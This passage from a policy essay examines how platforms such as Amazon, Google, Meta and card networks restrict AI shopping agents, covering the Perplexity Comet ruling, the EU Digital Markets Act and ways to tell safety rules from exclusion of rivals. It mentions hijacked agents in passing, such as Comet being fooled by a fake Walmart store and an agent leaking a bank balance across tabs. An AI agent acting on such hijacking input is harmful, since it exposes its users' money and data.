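Their treatment of the evidence of harm matters more for safety policy. They found Amazon's evidence on security limited. Only one risk in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. They thought the claim about a worse shopping experience was rather abstract, since customers had chosen to use the assistant and might not blame Amazon for the assistant's mistakes. The fake Walmart store that fooled Comet shows the danger to users is real, but banning Comet from Amazon wouldn't have protected anyone from a fake shop.

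The judges kept the ruling narrow: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as negligence law, or whether a company with more control over its agent could count as accessing a site. They noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

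Jake Karr of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, called the ruling "a win for user control". The ruling undoes the March injunction, but it doesn't give anyone a right to use an agent on an online store. Amazon may still look for ways to detect Comet and block it.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray conclude that an agent is less likely to violate the CFAA if the user's device contacts the website. A court might reach a different result for an agent that runs on its provider's computers, as ChatGPT Agent does. Two agents could therefore buy the same $36 cartridge for the same user, with the same risk of hijacking, but have different legal positions because their browsers run in different places.

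### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing in its petition that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" rogue agents (MLex, 2026). This resembles the argument for making platforms the enforcers, but Amazon wanted the power to exclude agents and did not offer to accept a duty to its customers. A software trade group supported Amazon and complained that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected Amazon's petition on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

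Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence about Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August ruling applied only to the facts then before the court, so new evidence about the servers could matter a great deal. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

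Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, saying that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

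An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that apps which buy from other businesses should act openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon has a similar agent, Buy for Me, which it began testing in 2025 and which buys products from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. Early in 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had included their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Under that opt-out standard, Muse could have used Amazon's store until Amazon objected, as it then did. If Amazon wanted all agents to ask first, Buy for Me would have to exclude any retailer that had never agreed to take part.

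Eric Goldman, an American law professor, argues that a simple rule won't work here. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he says that companies that run servers need legal power to fend off hostile attacks, but will claim more power than they need. He also worries that if sites rely on contracts instead, ordinary people will face legal risks from terms they have never read.

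### What carries over to browsers and operating systems

Amazon went to court partly because it had trouble recognising Comet. The maker of a browser or operating system can often identify the programs running on it, and could block an agent with an update before any judge looked at the security evidence. The agent's provider would then have to sue, and under American law it would usually have to show more than a refusal to help a competitor.

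An operating system's restrictions would also have wider effects than a single shop's. If Amazon turns a user away, they can still send the agent to another stationery shop. But if Android or iOS denies the agent the permissions it needs, the agent can't use any app on the phone, and changing phones is much harder than changing shops.

However, a browser maker can also have a better safety argument than Amazon had. A hijacked agent in a browser might read the user's bank balance in one tab and post it in another, while Amazon sees only what happens on its own site. A court that found Amazon's evidence thin might reasonably accept a browser maker's argument if the browser maker supported it with evidence.

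The ruling may even strengthen browser and operating-system makers. If providers move their agents from hosted computers to users' own devices to avoid liability under the CFAA, more agents will run on software that Google, Apple or Microsoft controls. These companies' controls would then apply to more of what agents do, which would help them stop hijackings but also make it easier for them to exclude rivals.

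### Do large platforms have to fight agents?

Jianghao Lin, Jiachen Zhu and colleagues argued in *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) that conflicts like Amazon's are almost unavoidable. They define a superplatform as a company that brings a vast range of other companies' services into one system. Such a company makes money by selling people's attention to advertisers, but when an agent browses for its user, the user doesn't see the ads. If people start every task by asking an agent, the agent also decides which services get traffic. Lin and colleagues conclude that superplatforms will have to restrict or even attack agents, though they present this as a prediction, not a recommendation.

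Their argument holds only if the company depends on attention for much of its income, cannot replace that income by charging agents or sellers, and keeps most of its users when it blocks the agents they like. To see how much the last condition matters, suppose a marketplace earns $3 in commission on an average order, plus 50 cents from advertising if a person does the browsing instead of an agent. If the marketplace blocks agents and people place 90% of the blocked orders themselves, it earns an average of $3.15 for each order the agents would have placed. If people place only 80% of them, it earns $2.80, less than the $3 it would have earned by letting the agents in.

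A marketplace that fears shoppers will start their searches elsewhere might still accept that for a while. Etsy and Walmart agreed in 2025 to sell through ChatGPT, presumably because they expected to gain more from new orders than they lost in advertising. The dispute over ByteDance's Doubao phone better fits the prediction that marketplaces will resist shopping agents, although Alibaba then let its own assistant shop on Taobao.

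The argument is also stronger for some platforms than for others. It is strongest for Google, because of its advertising business. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so a good agent from another company might help it sell phones, though Apple could lose commissions on apps. Card networks don't sell attention. And if Lin and colleagues are right about the new entrance, protecting agents from today's platforms could just transfer the platforms' power to whichever company runs the most popular agent.

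### Agents under the EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on very large companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In 2025, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels research group, examined whether the Act covers AI agents. The Act has no category for agents, but it covers operating systems, browsers, app stores and "virtual assistants". It defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and gives access to other services or controls physical devices based on those requests. A shopping agent fits that description fairly well.

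The rules apply to a service that fits the description only after the Commission designates that service individually. The usual thresholds are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company must also meet a size test. The Commission designated no virtual assistants in its first round, in September 2023. An agent's business users would be hard to count, because a shop that sells ink to an agent disguised as Chrome may not know it has dealt with an agent.

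A rival's agent can benefit from the Act even if no agent is designated. Under Article 6(7), the designated maker of an operating system must give other companies free access to the same features its own services use, so Google would have to let a rival's assistant use whatever Gemini uses on Android. The article doesn't cover browsers, so it wouldn't directly stop Google from giving its own agent powers in Chrome that it denied to others.

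Article 6(7) also has a security exception, which lets the company take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect its system's integrity. The company bears the burden of justifying them. The exception is close to the proportional restriction that Pattison and colleagues want for shops.

In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must apply this article to rival AI services on Android. The Act gives the Commission three months to propose measures and six to finish. Google objected that further rules could harm privacy, security and innovation. The security concern has some basis, because criminals have long used Android's accessibility services to read banking apps and tap through payments. An agent with Gemini's privileges could do similar damage if its provider were careless or dishonest.

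The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, has long criticised the EU's Digital Markets Act on broader grounds. It argues that forced access gives attackers more ways in, and that a company has less reason to build a feature if it must give that feature to competitors for free. The second objection is much weaker when competitors want only permission to use the phone on the owner's behalf than it would be if they demanded the use of Gemini itself.

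A similar dispute arose over WhatsApp under the EU's ordinary competition law. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, changed its terms for businesses to ban other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots from the app, while keeping its own chatbot, Meta AI. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that it intended to order access for rivals during the investigation. In March, Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year, for a fee.

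Heavy traffic costs Meta money, and a fee that covers that cost is milder than a ban. But a high enough fee would keep rivals out just as effectively. Regulators would have to compare the fee with Meta's cost of carrying the extra messages, and check whether Meta AI pays a similar one.

### Card networks and lawful purchases

Card networks don't usually compete with shopping agents, but they do compete with other ways to pay, which an agent could compare on every order. The US Department of Justice sued Visa in September 2024 for illegally monopolising the market for debit payments. It alleged that Visa handles more than 60% of American debit transactions, penalises shops and banks that send payments over other networks, and paid technology companies not to become competitors. Visa called the suit meritless and said it has many competitors. In June 2025, Judge John Koeltl refused to dismiss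 the case, finding the allegations legally sufficient without deciding whether they were true.

The allegations matter for agents because a safety rule could have the same effect as a penalty clause. If the law let agents pay only with tokens from the largest card networks, users would get spending limits and chargebacks, but a cheaper network might never get the chance to offer the same protection.

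Mastercard's control of payment tokens limited competition from other debit networks. A phone wallet pays with a token, but a rival network needs the real card number to process the payment, and Mastercard kept the records that match the two. The Federal Trade Commission found that Mastercard gave rivals the numbers for purchases in physical shops but refused to do so for online purchases, so online shops had to use Mastercard. Under a settlement announced in December 2022, Mastercard agreed to supply the numbers for online purchases too. The tokens stayed as secure as before, which suggests that the refusal had not been necessary for security.

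Networks can also influence what people buy when no competitor is involved. In July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving sites that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed several adult games. Itch.io, a smaller shop, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them, including many lawful works unrelated to the complaint. It restored the free ones about a week later.

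Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and it said it allows all lawful purchases. But Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had dealt with the payment processors and their banks rather than with Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to its brand. Visa said it makes no moral judgments about legal purchases and can't see which goods a customer buys.

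Both accounts could be true. A network can set a vague rule and threaten its member banks with penalties. The banks and processors can then ban more than the network asked for, leaving the shop with a decision that nobody admits making. A duty to prevent "harmful" purchases by agents would work through the same chain of contracts and could produce the same result.

Agents might also remove the limit that Visa described. A record such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent could help a bank refuse the wrong cartridge, but it could also let a network refuse a lawful book or game. Google's AP2 reduces this danger by keeping the list of goods separate from the payment details. Legislators who want networks to enforce spending limits could require that separation.

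### The case for a few strong enforcers

Openness still carries security risks, because every interface that a company opens to outside agents gives attackers something new to probe and needs maintenance. The broad powers that Chrome gave Anthropic's agent are one example. Even Google's limits on ad blockers had a genuine security purpose, and a rule that treated every restriction by a large company as suspicious would make such companies slower to close dangerous security gaps.

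A small number of enforcers may also be easier to supervise. A regulator with 100 inspectors could assign 20 to each of five browser and operating-system makers, but would have only one for every five companies if it had to supervise 500 agent providers. Large companies also have the assets to pay fines and can't easily disappear and reopen under another name, as some malicious developers in app stores do.

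But those inspectors would also have to count the safe agents a browser maker kept out and the honest purchases it stopped. Otherwise, the browser maker could improve its record by banning every rival's agent. With five enforcers, a bad decision also has a wider effect, because a wrongly excluded agent might lose half its users in a day.

The regulator could reduce costs for smaller browser makers by paying for a shared set of tests or accepting results from an independent laboratory. Then a company whose browser has a million users wouldn't have to build its own $5 million testing programme, and the largest companies wouldn't be the only ones able to comply.

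### Telling a safety rule from exclusion

Regulators can rarely prove why a company blocked an agent, and most companies have several reasons. Regulators can learn more from how the blocking rule works. They can ask whether the platform's own agent faces the same rule, whether a narrower rule would prevent most of the harm, and whether an outsider can appeal to someone other than the platform.

| Restriction | Same rule for the company's own product? | A narrower rule | Where an outsider can appeal |
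|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's block on Muse | No; Amazon's own agents work in its shop | Require agents to identify themselves and to get the user's approval before paying | The courts |
| Android's limits on using other apps' functions | Gemini can get system privileges; an ordinary app from the store can't | A published security test that any agent can take, including Gemini | The European Commission, in the EU |
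| WhatsApp's original ban on AI chatbots | No; Meta AI stayed | Traffic limits, or a fee that covers costs | Competition authorities |
| Mastercard's refusal to match online tokens to card numbers | No; Mastercard could process those payments itself | Supply the numbers securely to the network handling the payment | The Federal Trade Commission |
| Pressure on adult games | The networks sell no games | Refuse only unlawful content | No clear route; Valve said it couldn't get Mastercard to deal with it directly |

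The first question is the easiest to check but also the easiest to get around. A company can write a rule that applies to every agent but that only its own can satisfy, such as requiring a security chip found only in its phones. It may also favour a partner. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its new AI models on Google's Gemini, so a regulator examining how Apple treats Siri's rivals would also have to consider what Apple gains from that arrangement. The pressure from payment networks over adult games passes this test because the networks had no games of their own, but it still removed lawful products.

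An unequal rule can also be justified. Google can inspect Gemini's code and training but not those of a start-up's agent, so it might fairly ask the start-up for more evidence before granting the same access. Google should then say what evidence would be enough, and hold Gemini to the same maximum hijacking rate as the start-up's agent.

The regulator needs figures to judge whether a narrower rule would be enough. In the example of the blocked rival, the browser maker prevented $14,000 of harm at a cost of $700,000 to users. Suppose it had instead asked users to confirm any gift card purchase and any payment on a site they hadn't used before. If that stopped 60 of the 100 hijackings, it would have prevented $12,000 of harm. If it also interrupted 50,000 legitimate purchases, at 10 cents each, it would have cost users $5,000. A company that still insisted on the full block would have to explain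 why preventing another $2,000 of harm justified taking another $695,000 worth of its customers' time.

Appeals are harder to design, because speed matters to both platforms and developers. A browser maker that discovers an attack on a popular agent should be able to suspend the agent within minutes. But a start-up whose agent stays suspended during a two-year court case may go out of business before it wins. One solution is to let the platform suspend an agent immediately, but end the suspension automatically unless the platform gives its evidence to an independent reviewer within a fixed period. The June draft of Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act does not include this kind of automatic expiry.

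The reviewer would often have to see the evidence in private, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would show attackers how to exploit it. The provider, which may compete with the platform, needs enough detail to fix its agent. The reviewer could give the details to the provider's security staff first and publish them after the fix, as security researchers already do with flaws in ordinary software.
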